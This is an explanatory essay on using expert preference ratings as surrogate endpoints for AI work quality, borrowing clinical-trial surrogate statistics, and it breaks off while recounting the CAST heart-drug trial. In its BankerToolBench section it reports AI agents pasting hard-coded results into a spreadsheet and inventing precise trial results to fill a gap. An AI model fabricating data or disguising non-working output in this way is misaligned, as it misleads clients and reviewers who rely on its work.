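# Expert preference ratings as surrogate endpoints for real-world AI task success

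## What it means to use expert ratings as a stand-in for success

Expert preference ratings are a common way of grading AI systems on professional work. An experienced accountant, doctor or programmer compares two deliverables (finished pieces of work, such as reports, spreadsheets or code changes) and picks the better one, usually without knowing who or what produced them. The rating stands in for the later result that the customer mostly cares about, such as whether the investment paid off, the patient recovered or people use the software.

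Medical researchers call such a stand-in a surrogate endpoint. The FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group's *BEST (Biomarkers, EndpointS, and other Tools) Resource* (2016), a glossary from the US drug regulator and the National Institutes of Health, defines it as something that a clinical trial measures instead of directly observing how a patient "feels, functions, or survives". For instance, blood pressure can stand in for deaths from heart disease. The deaths are the true endpoint, meaning the outcome that matters in itself. Early definitions of a surrogate covered only biomarkers, which are measured characteristics of the body. Later ones also included intermediate outcomes, as *Survival and Surrogate Biomarkers in Interventional Oncology Trials* recounts. Applying the term to a professional's opinion of a spreadsheet stretches it further. The closest term in the medical glossary is probably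 the clinician-reported outcome, a trained professional's judgement of a patient's condition. It comes with the caveat that a clinician cannot directly assess symptoms that only the patient knows about. A banker who grades a report for a client she has never met has much the same problem.

### From the rating to the result

Suppose a logistics company asks its bank whether buying a smaller rival would raise earnings per share. A language model drafts a report and a supporting spreadsheet. A senior banker compares the report blind with one by a human analyst and prefers the model's. The bank accepts the report and sends it to the client, whose finance director uses it to set a bid. Three years later, the purchase has either paid off or not. The banker's preference is good evidence about the purchase only if the reports bankers prefer are more likely to be accepted and used, and using them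 leads to better bids and more successful purchases.

Expert ratings can be wrong. *BankerToolBench* (Lau, Dücker et al., 2026) tested AI agents on the tasks of junior investment bankers and had bankers choose blind between pairs of deliverables. When the researchers asked about points the bankers might have forgotten, many admitted missing critical checks, such as whether the key cells of a spreadsheet held formulas or typed-in numbers. The two look identical until somebody changes an input. One agent, asked to model a purchase of PagerDuty by Datadog, did the arithmetic in a Python script and pasted in the answers, so the results would not have updated if a banker had changed the purchase price. Another agent found no source for one drug in a table of competing treatments and filled the gap with precise, invented trial results. A grader in a hurry could easily prefer that table to one that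 left the gap blank.

A rubric is a list of criteria that a grader scores one by one, which helps keep the grader from overlooking any. The rubrics in BankerToolBench average 150 pass/fail checks per task. Each check has a weight from 1 ("nice to have") to 10 ("critical"), and the score is the weighted percentage of checks that the deliverable passes. But a rubric score is still a judgement made before anyone has used the work, and Lau and colleagues warn that even a deliverable scoring above 95 can be unfit to send to a client.

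An expert may prefer one of two reports and still find it unusable, so a preference does not establish that the work is acceptable. In 172 evaluations of work by GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, 21 bankers judged none of it "sendable as-is". Those models date from early 2026, and newer ones have improved. In October, Claude Fable 5.1 led Vals AI's *Excel Modeling Benchmark* (2026), which tests the building of financial models, with 76.67% accuracy, but accuracy on that test does not translate into a share of reports that a banker would send. Acceptance also depends on the judge. *Better Deck or Different Judge?* (Gibert, Despujols and Rochet, 2026) gave seventeen bank presentations to a panel of LLM judges, which are language models that grade in place of people. Three of the judges would each have sent nine or ten of the presentations without changes, while three others would have sent none.

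Success also depends on how people use the work. The finance director may read the first page and ignore the spreadsheet, or the bank may rewrite half the report before sending it. More than half of the bankers in the BankerToolBench study would have used the AI output as a starting point, according to The Decoder's *500 investment bankers review AI outputs and find none ready*. The client would then read a mix of the model's work and the banker's corrections, while the rating would apply to the original draft, which the client never saw. A draft with obvious, easily fixed faults could even be more useful in practice than a polished one with hidden faults.

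The last link is between how a reader uses a report and how the resulting decision turns out. The result also depends on luck, such as whether fuel prices rise or a big customer leaves, so a sound report can precede a bad purchase and a careless report a good one. Researchers can sometimes measure this link directly. In *Decision-Oriented Text Evaluation*, Huang, Wang and Chen (2025) had investors pick stocks using only a market report, and graded the report by whether the picks were right. Three experienced human investors were right 42 to 51% of the time after reading journalists' end-of-day reports, and 53 to 57% of the time after reading GPT-4o's reports on the same companies. The three made only a few trades a day for about a month, so this is weak evidence for GPT-4o as a market commentator. It does show that researchers can grade a text by what readers do with it, and that a professional's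 version need not do better.

### Win rates and rankings

A single comparison is weak evidence, so evaluators collect many and report a win rate, which is the share of comparisons in which the expert prefers the model's deliverable. The win rate can depend heavily on how ties are counted. Suppose experts make 100 comparisons with human work, prefer the model's version in 40, prefer the human's in 45 and call 15 a tie. If ties count as failures, the win rate is 40%. If each tie counts as half a win, it is 47.5%, and if ties are dropped, it is 47.1%. If ties count as successes, it is 55%, which makes the model appear to have overtaken the professionals.

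A win rate is nearly impossible to interpret without its rule for ties, because published papers count ties differently. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's comparison of models with professionals, codes a tie as 0.5 when measuring agreement between graders but combines wins and ties in a headline result. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026), which estimates the economic value of AI work per unit of energy, uses a "win-tie rate" that counts every tie as a success.

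A win rate also depends on the opponent. To rank several models that have not all met each other, evaluators often use the Bradley-Terry model, named after the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. It gives each competitor a single number for strength and assumes that the chance of winning depends only on the two strengths. If A has strength a and B has strength b, then

P(expert prefers A to B) = eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ)

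Fitting the statistical model means finding the strengths that make the observed preferences most probable. For example, two AI models, A and B, may never have been compared directly, but each has been compared with the same human analyst. Experts prefer A's reports to the analyst's in 60 of 100 comparisons, and B's in 40 of 100, with no ties. If the analyst's strength is set at 0, A's strength is the log of its odds against the analyst, ln(60/40), or about 0.41. B's is about −0.41. The formula then predicts that experts would prefer A to B 69% of the time, and A ranks first.

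The single number is convenient, but it rests on the assumption that everyone judges on one scale from worse to better, so it cannot represent a case where A tends to beat B, B tends to beat C and C tends to beat A. It also counts every preference equally, regardless of the stakes. If a client gains $1,000 whenever it uses the preferred report of a pair, and A wins 60 of 100 pairs while B wins 40, A is ahead by $20,000. If one of A's 100 reports also contains a wrong figure that costs the client $500,000, that error adds at most one lost comparison to the ranking, and it has no effect if the grader misses it.

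### Why evaluators use ratings at all

Evaluators could instead wait to see what happens to the client. Medical researchers have faced the same choice for decades, and *Utilizing surrogate endpoints in clinical research* lists their reasons for using surrogates: the outcomes are rare, follow-up takes a long time, or direct measurement is too expensive, hard to organise or unethical. Most of these reasons also apply to AI. The logistics company, for example, won't know for three years whether its purchase paid off, and by then the model that wrote the report will be long obsolete.

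People tend to underestimate the rarity of serious failures as a reason to use expert ratings instead of real-world outcomes. Suppose that 1% of a model's reports contain an error serious enough to make a deal fail, and a new version halves that to 0.5%. By the usual standards (a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the difference), an evaluator would need to follow roughly 4,700 reports from each version. The evaluator would need about 200 comparisons to detect that experts prefer one version 60% of the time.

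Outcomes are also confounded by factors other than the quality of the work. For example, clients who pay for better reports may also have better managers. Random assignment helps with that, but market luck still affects outcomes. Huang and colleagues addressed this by having their investors predict only as far as the day's close or the next morning's opening. For long-term investors, however, a one-day price move is itself a surrogate.

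Some outcomes are never observed: a client who decides against a purchase does not find out what it would have earned. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026) describes how product teams create a similar problem for themselves. Once a team starts releasing changes based on offline scores alone, it stops running the experiments that would have measured how those changes affected users. The scores could then stop tracking user outcomes without any visible change in the team's remaining data.

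### Three questions that sound alike

People who defend or attack expert ratings are often answering different questions.

Whether raters agree with each other depends heavily on what the evaluator asks them. Bankers who graded the same deliverables against the same BankerToolBench rubric agreed 84.6% of the time. When bankers instead gave an overall opinion, such as how close the work was to being ready to send, a second banker agreed with a favourable answer well under half the time. Low agreement limits how informative a single rating can be. High agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because two bankers who don't click on the cells can miss the same error and give the same rating.

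Another question is whether ratings track outcomes across single deliverables, for example whether the reports experts like lead to better decisions than the reports they dislike. Statisticians call this relationship individual-level surrogacy. The question is the right one for someone choosing which of two drafts to send.

A buyer choosing between two models, or a developer deciding whether to release a new version, needs to know whether a model that gains in ratings also gains in outcomes. An intervention is a change such as a new model, a revised prompt or, in medicine, a new drug. Ratings have trial-level surrogacy if the effects of interventions on the ratings predict their effects on the true endpoint.

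Even if expert ratings track success across single deliverables, that doesn't show they can stand in for success. In a hypothetical example, an old and a new model each write 100 reports, and experts compare each report with a human analyst's version. The new model differs only in that it lays out its pages better. Because of the layout, the experts prefer 30 of its reports that they would otherwise have rejected, although the analysis is the same.

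| | Expert prefers the model's report | Sound decisions from those | Expert prefers the analyst's report | Sound decisions from using the model's anyway | Sound decisions in all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 50 | 40 (80%) | 50 | 20 (40%) | 60 |
| New model | 80 | 52 (65%) | 20 | 8 (40%) | 60 |

For both models, the reports that experts prefer do clearly better than the rest, so a study of individual reports would find the ratings informative. Yet when the win rate rises from 50% to 80%, the client still makes the same number of sound decisions.

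Medicine has a similar problem. Breast cancer patients whose tumours disappear under drug treatment before surgery survive longer than those whose tumours don't. But *Timing and extent of response in colorectal cancer* reports that across randomised trials of different treatments, a treatment's effect on tumour disappearance accounted for only 9% of its effect on long-term prognosis. Researchers who want to use AI predictions of disease as trial endpoints face the same problem. *Artificial intelligence surrogates for treatment effect estimation with before-and-after data* (2026) cautions that the properties of a good predictor differ from those of a good surrogate.

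Schultzberg proves formally that a surrogate can meet a strict standard on single users within every intervention even when its gains don't predict gains in the outcome, and that it can fail that standard every time even when its gains match the outcome's exactly. A win rate may therefore still be useful for choosing between models even if ratings track outcomes only weakly across single reports. To check whether it is, an evaluator needs ratings and outcomes from a number of past changes, because with only one pair of models the two could have risen together by chance.

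### Naming the true endpoint

Answering these questions requires a definition of success. According to *Study Designs and Statistical Analyses for Biomarker Research*, anyone using a surrogate must specify the clinical endpoint, the class of intervention and the population, but the claim "expert ratings predict success" specifies none of these.

In the acquisition example, the client wants the purchase to be profitable. If the bank's fee depends on the deal closing, the bank benefits from a report that makes the purchase look attractive. The finance director may be most satisfied with a report that confirms what the board already wanted. An expert's preference could predict any one of these outcomes without predicting the others. Similarly, in health care, a reassuring answer can please a patient but delay the treatment that would have led to recovery.

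A usable definition of success is narrow. In Schultzberg's example, an AI agent answers customer support requests, and offline graders judge whether each reply resolves the request correctly under company policy. The true endpoint is that the problem is solved, with no hand-off to a human and no further contact from the customer within seven days. This endpoint would count it as a failure if a customer was at first satisfied with a wrong answer but wrote back within those seven days.

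The population needs the same care, because changing it can reverse the result. In Huang and colleagues' study of market reports, human investors did better with GPT-4o's end-of-day reports than with the journalists', but all three language models acting as investors did better with the journalists'.

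## How statisticians test whether a surrogate endpoint can be trusted

A new model can get better ratings but worse results, even though higher ratings are associated with success for every model studied. Suppose deliverables succeed 80% of the time if experts rate them well and 40% if experts rate them poorly. Experts rate half of an old model's work well, so it succeeds 60% of the time. If they rate 70% of a new model's work well and nothing else has changed, the new model should succeed 68% of the time (0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 40%).

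But suppose the new model's polish hides errors, so that its well-rated work succeeds only 65% of the time. Its overall success rate is then 0.7 × 65% + 0.3 × 40% = 57.5%, lower than the old model's. Well-rated work still succeeds more often than poorly rated work, by 40 percentage points for the old model and 25 for the new one, so an evaluator who checked only whether ratings correlate with success would miss the decline.

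In *Criteria for surrogate end points*, Chen, Geng and Jia (2007) defined the surrogate paradox as a case where a treatment improves the surrogate, and improving the surrogate improves the true endpoint, yet the treatment makes the true endpoint worse. They also showed that a surrogate can meet several of the field's established criteria and still produce the paradox.

### How a surrogate goes wrong

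Thomas Fleming and David DeMets, two American biostatisticians, drew the main ways for a surrogate to fail in a 1996 article in the *Annals of Internal Medicine*. In simplified form, their diagrams look like this:

```
Reliable surrogate
  Disease ------> Surrogate ------> True endpoint
  Intervention -> Surrogate

Surrogate off the causal path
  Disease ------> Surrogate
  Disease ------> True endpoint
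  Intervention -> Surrogate

Surrogate on one of several paths
  Disease ------> Surrogate ------> True endpoint
  Disease ------> Other path -----> True endpoint
  Intervention -> Surrogate

Intervention with effects of its own
  Disease ------> Surrogate ------> True endpoint
  Intervention -> Surrogate
  Intervention -------------------> True endpoint
```

In professional work, the worker's skill and care can play the role that disease plays in medicine, affecting both the surrogate and the outcome. Careful analysts tend to produce both tidy pages and correct figures, so tidy pages go with success. But tidiness doesn't cause success, so a model that learns only to be tidy will get higher ratings without succeeding more often. If experts read the report but not the spreadsheet, the rating covers only one of several paths to success, and a model that fixes the spreadsheet gets no credit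 for it. The intervention itself caused the hidden errors in the example, just as drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats caused deaths in a famous trial.

A blind rating is never on the causal path, because the client never sees it, but the quality the expert is trying to perceive may be. Ratings are a safe way to judge a change if it improves that quality rather than only the expert's impression of it.

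Tyler VanderWeele, an epidemiologist at Harvard, traced the paradox to three sources in a 2013 article in *Biometrics*. One is a direct effect of the intervention on the outcome, as in the last diagram.

Another problem is confounding between the surrogate and the outcome. Suppose that a bank writes longer reports for its biggest clients, who also have better managers, and that experts prefer long reports. Long, well-rated reports will then be correlated with successful purchases. If length makes finance directors miss the main risk, a model that writes longer reports will get better ratings but cause worse purchases. Randomly assigning clients to models doesn't solve this, because the link between length and success still comes from records in which nobody assigned length at random.

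The third source is a lack of transitivity, in which the intervention improves the surrogate for some people but the surrogate affects the outcome for others. Suppose 70% of clients are large firms whose own analysts redo the work, so they succeed 60% of the time whatever the report's rating. The other 30% are small firms, which succeed 90% of the time with a well-rated report and 30% of the time with a poorly rated one. A new model raises the share of well-rated reports from 50% to 80% for large firms but lowers it from 50% to 30% for small ones. Overall, the well-rated share rises from 50% to 65%, but success falls from 60% to 56.4%. There are no hidden errors here, and no confounding within either group. An evaluator could catch the problem by looking at the two groups separately. Medical statisticians have started to do the same with patients, and Li and Wei (2026), in *SurroPilot*, present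 software that looks for subgroups in which a surrogate works better or worse.

### Prentice's criteria

The first formal test came from Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*. He wanted a surrogate to give a valid test of whether a treatment has any effect at all on the true endpoint. If Z is the intervention, S the surrogate and T the true endpoint, his central criterion is

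P(T | S, Z) = P(T | S)

One condition is that once you know a patient's surrogate result, also knowing which treatment they had doesn't help you predict the true endpoint. The other three are that the treatment affects the surrogate, the treatment affects the true endpoint, and the surrogate predicts the true endpoint.

To see why the criterion helps, split the success rate by rating:

P(success | model) = P(success | well rated, model) × P(well rated | model) + P(success | poorly rated, model) × P(poorly rated | model)

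If the criterion holds, the success rates on the right are the same for both models, and only the shares of well-rated and poorly rated work can differ. The 68% was calculated on that assumption. The new model does not meet the criterion, because its well-rated work succeeds 65% of the time, compared with 80% for the old model's.

The criterion is very strict. Prentice discusses whether "advanced" breast cancer could stand in for death from breast cancer in trials of screening. The definition of "advanced" has to be broad enough that women without that diagnosis have almost no risk of dying of the disease, but narrow enough that screened and unscreened women who get the diagnosis die at the same rate. There may be no definition that meets both requirements.

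A surrogate is also valid only for particular treatments. Prentice gives the example of blood pressure, which may be a surrogate for heart disease when comparing drugs that lower blood pressure but is unlikely to be one for drugs that lower cholesterol. Similarly, expert ratings might be a fair test of a change that gives a model better source data but a poor test of a change to its writing style.

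Even a surrogate that satisfies the central criterion can mislead, because gains and losses can cancel. Buyse and Molenberghs (1998), in *Criteria for the Validation of Surrogate Endpoints in Randomized Experiments*, constructed a case with three surrogate categories, in which 20%, 50% and 80% of patients have the outcome regardless of treatment. The treatment raises the share of patients in the lowest category from 10% to 30% and in the highest from 30% to 50%, while the middle category shrinks from 60% to 20%. Yet 56% of patients have the outcome with or without treatment. Similarly, a model that produced more excellent work and more terrible work would move ratings on a three-grade scale toward both extremes, but its success rate could stay the same. Prentice has to assume that exact cancellation doesn't occur. Berger (2004), in *Does the Prentice criterion validate surrogate endpoints?*,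 stresses that, contrary to popular belief, the criterion doesn't let researchers infer an effect on the true endpoint from a significant effect on the surrogate.

The criterion is also hard to prove, because it requires a difference to be zero, and a small study can miss a difference that exists. Buyse and Molenberghs illustrate this with a trial of interferon-α in 190 patients with an eye disease that gradually destroys vision. The surrogate was losing at least two lines on an eye chart by six months, and the true endpoint was losing at least three lines by one year. The drug was harmful, with 54% of patients on it reaching the true endpoint, against 38% on placebo. The odds of reaching it were 1.93 times as high on the drug. After adjustment for the surrogate, the odds ratio fell to 1.44 and was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.34). The surrogate formally met the criterion, but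 a ratio of 1.44 is hardly evidence that the drug affected the true endpoint only through the surrogate.

### The proportion of the effect explained

Freedman, Graubard and Schatzkin (1992), in *Statistical Validation of Intermediate Endpoints for Chronic Diseases*, proposed measuring how much of the treatment effect the surrogate accounts for, instead of testing whether it accounts for everything. Let β be the effect of treatment on the true endpoint, and β_S the effect that remains after adjusting for the surrogate. Then

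proportion explained = 1 − β_S / β

The proportion is 1 if adjustment removes the whole effect and 0 if it removes none of it. Freedman and colleagues suggested accepting a surrogate only if the lower end of the proportion's 95% confidence interval is above a threshold such as 0.5 or 0.75.

They tested the method on a trial in which 3,806 men with high cholesterol took either a cholesterol-lowering drug or a placebo for an average of 7.4 years. The drug's effect on heart attacks and deaths from heart disease was −0.261 on the log-odds scale, and −0.131 after adjusting for cholesterol levels at one year, so cholesterol explained about half of the benefit. But the confidence interval for that proportion ran from 0.07 to 5.91, which is too wide to be much use because a proportion should lie between 0 and 1.

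The interval is usable only if the treatment effect is very large compared with its uncertainty. Freedman and colleagues calculated that, even when a surrogate truly explains the whole effect, a trial whose effect is twice its standard error has at best a 39% chance of showing that the surrogate explains more than half. That maximum rises to 92% when the effect is four times its standard error. Few trials find effects that clear, and researchers who have found one no longer need a surrogate for that treatment.

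The "proportion" can also fall outside 0 to 1, even with unlimited data. In the example of the two models, the new model's overall effect on success is −2.5 points. Its effect is −15 points among well-rated deliverables and zero among poorly rated ones. The old model's deliverables are split 50/50 between these groups, so weighting the two effects equally gives an adjusted effect of −7.5 points. The proportion explained is then 1 − (−7.5/−2.5) = −2, or −200%. It is negative because the better ratings and the hidden errors push success in opposite directions, which a proportion cannot describe. Freedman and colleagues would have stopped before this calculation, because their procedure first rejects any surrogate for which the treatment effect differs between levels of the surrogate.

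Buyse and Molenberghs therefore recommended splitting the measure in two. The relative effect is the treatment's effect on the true endpoint divided by its effect on the surrogate. The adjusted association is how strongly surrogate and true endpoint go together among patients who had the same treatment. For normally distributed measurements on a standardised scale, they show that

proportion explained = adjusted association / relative effect

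so the proportion explained mixes a fact about individual patients with a fact about the treatment. It can go above 1 just because the treatment moves the surrogate much more than the outcome.

In the eye trial, Buyse and Molenberghs estimated the adjusted association much more precisely than the relative effect. When they used visual acuity itself (the number of letters read correctly) at six months and one year, the adjusted association was 0.75, with an interval of 0.69 to 0.82, and the relative effect was 1.45, with an interval of −0.48 to 3.39. A moderate number of patients is enough to show that a surrogate goes with the outcome, but data from the same patients may provide almost no information about whether a treatment that improves the surrogate also improves the outcome.

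### Comparing effects across many trials

Even a perfectly measured relative effect comes from one treatment, and the next treatment may not follow the same pattern.

In 1997, the statisticians Michael Daniels and Michael Hughes used trials of AIDS drugs to test whether a drug's effect on CD4 cells (immune cells that HIV destroys) predicted its effect on progression to AIDS or death. They treated each trial as one data point, made up of the drug's effect on the surrogate and its effect on the true endpoint, and fitted a line through the points while allowing for error in both measurements.

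Buyse, Molenberghs and colleagues (2000), in *The validation of surrogate endpoints in meta-analyses of randomized experiments*, developed a version that also uses the data on individual patients. In a first stage, for patient j in trial i,

S_ij = m_i + α_i Z_ij + error

T_ij = n_i + β_i Z_ij + error

Here α_i and β_i are the treatment's effects on the surrogate and on the true endpoint in trial i, and m_i and n_i are the averages without treatment. The squared correlation between the two error terms is the individual-level R². It measures whether patients who do unusually well on the surrogate, given their trial and treatment, also do unusually well on the true endpoint. The second stage fits a line across trials:

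β_i = a + b α_i + error

The trial-level R² is the share of the variation in β_i that this line explains. In lecture slides on the method, Burzykowski calls a surrogate valid at the trial level if this R² is close to 1.

Here is an invented record of six past changes to a model, with the effects measured precisely enough to ignore their errors:

| Change | Effect on win rate (points) | Effect on success rate (points) |
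|---|---|---|
| A | +2 | +1 |
| B | +5 | +1 |
| C | +8 | +5 |
| D | +10 | +3 |
| E | +14 | +8 |
| F | +15 | +6 |

The best-fitting line has a slope of 0.49 and an intercept of −0.43, so each extra point of win rate is associated with about half a point of success. The trial-level R² is 0.78. With real data, errors in the measured effects would obscure the relationship, and evaluators would have to correct for them.

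A high R² is not enough to make a surrogate safe, because R² measures how tightly the points fit a line, whatever the line's height or slope. If every success effect in the table were 6 points lower, the R² would still be exactly 0.78. All six changes would still have improved the ratings, but four would have reduced success and one would have left it unchanged. Evaluators therefore have to check the line's height and slope as well as the R².

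The approach also needs many trials that measured both endpoints, which are the expensive trials that surrogates are meant to replace. The pattern across trials is only a correlation, because researchers randomised the patients within each trial but not the size of each treatment's effect on the surrogate. If changes A to F all improved a model's reasoning, the line may not apply to a seventh change that improves only its prose.

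### The surrogate threshold effect

In 2006, Tomasz Burzykowski and Marc Buyse used the fitted line to define the surrogate threshold effect, the smallest effect on the surrogate from which researchers can predict, with stated confidence, at least some benefit on the true endpoint. It is the point at which the lower limit of the 95% prediction interval for the true effect crosses zero.

For the six changes, a gain of x points in win rate predicts a success gain of −0.43 + 0.49x. The lower limit is that figure minus

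2.78 × 1.5 × √(1 + 1/6 + (x − 9)²/128)

The 2.78 comes from the t distribution for six data points, 1.5 is the typical distance of a point from the line, 9 is the average gain in win rate, and 128 is the sum of the squared differences from that average. The lower limit of the interval reaches zero when the gain in win rate (x) is about 10 points. A 5-point gain in win rate predicts a 2-point gain in success, but the interval runs from −2.7 to +6.8, so the change could well lower success. A 12-point gain gives an interval from +0.8 to +10.1.

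Unlike R², the threshold depends on the height of the line. In the version of the table with 6 points subtracted, it rises above 33 points, over twice the largest gain on record, so an evaluator would correctly conclude that no realistic gain in ratings was reassuring. The threshold is also in the same units as the decision, so I suspect most product teams would find it easier to use than a correlation. Its weakness is that it depends on the number of trials as well as the quality of the surrogate. With few trials, the prediction interval is wide, so even a good surrogate will have a high threshold.

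### Principal surrogacy

Constantine Frangakis and Donald Rubin raised a more basic objection to Prentice's criterion in 2002. The criterion compares the old model's well-rated work with the new model's, but the two sets of work may come from different kinds of task. If the new model gets good ratings on hard tasks that the old one failed, its well-rated work could have a lower success rate even without any hidden errors.

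They proposed sorting cases by what the surrogate would be under each treatment. A principal surrogate is one for which the treatment has no effect on the outcome wherever it leaves the surrogate unchanged. Take the two models again, with 200 tasks, and suppose that no task gets a worse rating under the new model. Both columns for the new model fit the observed success rates of 65% for well-rated and 40% for poorly rated work:

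| Rating of the work | Tasks | Successes, old model | Successes, new model, if errors are only in newly well-rated work | Successes, new model, if errors are in all well-rated work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good from both models | 100 | 80 | 80 | 65 |
| Good only from the new model | 40 | 16 | 11 | 26 |
| Poor from both models | 60 | 24 | 24 | 24 |
| Total | 200 | 120 | 115 | 115 |

If the errors are only in the newly well-rated work, ratings meet Frangakis and Rubin's condition, because success changes only where the rating changes. But success falls where the rating rises, so a principal surrogate can still produce the paradox. In 2008, Peter Gilbert and Michael Hudgens added the requirement that a large enough effect on the surrogate must come with an effect on the outcome. If the errors are in all well-rated work, Frangakis and Rubin's condition fails, even though better ratings go with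 more success in the middle row.

In medicine this is mostly a theoretical tool, because each patient receives either the drug or the placebo, and nobody sees what the surrogate would have been with the other. AI evaluators, by contrast, can run both models on the same task, have experts rate both deliverables, and see which row of the table the task belongs in. The client will still use only one deliverable, but if the evaluator picks it at random, they can estimate the success rates in each row. This requires a large sample, since a difference between 16 and 11 successes in 40 tasks could easily be chance.

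### The surrogate index

A single measurement rarely covers every path from an intervention to its outcome, so economists have combined several. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2019), in *The Surrogate Index*, use historical data to predict a long-term outcome from a set of short-term measurements. They then compute the prediction for everyone in a new experiment and compare the averages:

estimated effect = average index with the intervention − average index without it

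When the method was applied to a job training programme in California, employment data from the first year and a half were enough to estimate the programme's effect on employment over nine years. The standard errors were 35% smaller than those from using the actual nine-year outcomes.

The method needs three main assumptions. The experiment must assign the intervention at random, or effectively at random after accounting for what researchers know about the participants. The intervention must affect the outcome only through the short-term measurements, which is Prentice's criterion applied to the measurements as a set. And the relationship between the measurements and the outcome must be the same in the historical data as in the experiment. *Artificial intelligence surrogates for treatment effect estimation with before-and-after data* classes assumptions similar to the last two as untestable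 when nobody has yet observed outcomes for the people who received the treatment.

An index built only from the old model's ratings would predict 68% success for the new model, and would be as wrong as before. Adding a measurement of errors, such as whether a spreadsheet's totals update when someone changes an input, could fix this. But the historical data would have to include enough polished work with errors to estimate how often such work fails. If the old model's errors were always obvious, the data would contain no such examples.

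Evaluators can avoid relying on these assumptions if they follow up a random sample of the new model's work. Ji, Lei and Zrnic (2026), in *Predictions as Surrogates*, connect the older statistics of surrogates to a method that uses AI predictions for all cases and corrects them with a few real outcomes. In its simplest form,

estimated success = average prediction for all work + average of (actual − predicted) for the followed-up work

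With a large enough sample, the correction in the example would be about −10.5 points, which brings 68% back to 57.5%. Ji and colleagues also recalibrate the predictions so that, in large samples, using them is never worse than using the real outcomes alone.

The gain can be small, though. Ratings explain about 5% of the variation in success across the new model's deliverables, so even unlimited ratings would reduce the number of outcomes needed by only about 5%.

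### Cut-offs and the dispute over them

Regulators and assessment bodies have to decide how good a surrogate must be. The US Food and Drug Administration sets no numerical cut-off for its accelerated approval pathway, which dates from 1992. It asks whether an effect on the surrogate is "reasonably likely" to predict a clinical benefit, and it depends on someone finishing the further trials it requires to confirm that benefit. According to Li and Wei, the agency has withdrawn accelerated approval for 31 cancer drugs, 25 of them since 2020, and for nine uses of drugs outside cancer. Some of these withdrawals had commercial reasons, so the figures are not a count of failed surrogates.

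Germany's Institute for Quality and Efficiency in Health Care (IQWiG), which assesses the benefits of drugs for the public health system, does use numbers. IQWiG's *Validity of surrogate endpoints in oncology* (2011) proposes the following rules for the correlation R between effects on the surrogate and effects on the outcome, provided that the evidence is highly reliable:

| Correlation between effects | Equivalent R² | Conclusion |
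|---|---|---|
| 0.85 or more | 0.72 or more | The surrogate is valid |
| Between 0.7 and 0.85 | 0.49 to 0.72 | Unclear, so use the surrogate threshold effect |
| 0.7 or less | 0.49 or less | The surrogate is not valid |

Under IQWiG's rules, a correlation counts as high only if its lower confidence limit is at least 0.85. The correlation across the six model changes is 0.88, but its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.24 to 0.99, so the validity of the ratings would be unclear. A developer would need the whole confidence interval for a new model's gain in win rate to lie above the threshold of 10 points.

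IQWiG also grades the reliability of the validation studies, and weaker studies can support only an "indication" or a "hint" of benefit instead of proof. It reviewed 21 publications on surrogates in colon and breast cancer, and none consistently met recognised quality standards.

The case against such rules is that hardly any surrogates pass them. *Evaluation of surrogate validation approaches accepted in German health technology assessment* (Buch and Schönstein, 2025) simulated cancer trials in which the true correlation was 0.85. With five trials of 1,000 patients each and a drug that cut the rates of both progression and death by 30%, the threshold method had only about a 40% chance of delivering proof. The chance exceeded 80% only when the drug halved both rates. Buch and Schönstein suggest looser rules, which would benefit their employer, the drug company Boehringer Ingelheim. They are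 right that five trials is a typical number early on. The correlation rule did even worse in their simulations, but this is unsurprising, because a surrogate whose true correlation is exactly 0.85 should rarely produce a lower confidence limit above 0.85.

I think a better objection is that a correlation depends on which trials are in the sample. Dropping the two smallest changes, A and B, from the table of six lowers the slope only slightly, from 0.49 to 0.41, but it lowers the correlation from 0.88 to 0.65. On the point estimate alone, that would turn a valid surrogate into an invalid one. A developer whose changes are all similar in size will tend to get low correlations even from decent ratings, while mediocre ratings can produce a high correlation if the sample includes a few very bad old models.

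A fixed threshold also ignores the consequences of being wrong, which are much more serious for a cancer drug than for a change to a slide template. IQWiG itself acknowledges that no threshold for proving validity is generally accepted. The argument for setting one anyway is that a drug company would otherwise choose its own after seeing the data. Buch and Schönstein report that IQWiG is the only body of its kind in Europe to set numerical thresholds.

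## Heart drugs that improved the measurement and raised deaths

In April 1989, more than 200,000 Americans were taking encainide or flecainide, two drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats, according to a manufacturers' estimate repeated in *Consequences of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (Maloney, 1989). That month, a trial found that the drugs more than doubled the death rate among people who had survived a heart attack. The drugs had already reduced every trial patient's extra heartbeats by at least 80%.

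### Why doctors suppressed extra heartbeats

A heart attack kills part of the heart muscle, and the damaged heart often produces extra beats, which start in the lower chambers before the normal signal arrives. Bigger, Weld and Rolnitzky (1982), in *Which postinfarction ventricular arrhythmias should be treated?*, recorded the heartbeats of 430 survivors for 24 hours and followed them for at least a year. The 26% with ten or more extra beats an hour were 2.6 times as likely to die within the year as the rest.

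Bigger and colleagues found that extra beats were much more common in weak hearts, which also fail more often, but the beats still predicted death after they accounted for other risk factors. The beats could plausibly cause death, because an extra beat can turn into ventricular fibrillation, in which the lower chambers quiver instead of pumping, and which kills within minutes. Drugs could control about 90% of these arrhythmias. If the beats had caused the whole difference in risk, suppressing them would have cut deaths in the high-risk group by about 60%.

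Some evidence cast doubt on the idea that suppressing extra beats would save lives. Echt, Liebson and colleagues (1991) acknowledge in *Mortality and Morbidity in Patients Receiving Encainide, Flecainide, or Placebo* that earlier trials of antiarrhythmic drugs had failed to show a lower long-term risk of sudden death. But those trials were small, so people who believed in the drugs could blame the results on sample size. Beta blockers, an older kind of heart drug, did save lives after heart attacks, though according to Maloney this was apparently not because they suppressed extra beats.

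### How the trial worked

The US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute sponsored the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST). An earlier pilot study of 500 patients had compared four drugs with a placebo to see which suppressed extra heartbeats safely, but it was not meant to test whether suppression saved lives.

CAST began enrolling patients in 1987. According to the sponsor's description, *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*, patients needed at least six extra heartbeats an hour on a portable recorder, with mild symptoms or none. Their ejection fraction, the share of the blood in the main pumping chamber that each beat pushes out, could be no higher than 55% if they were within 90 days of their heart attack, or 40% otherwise.

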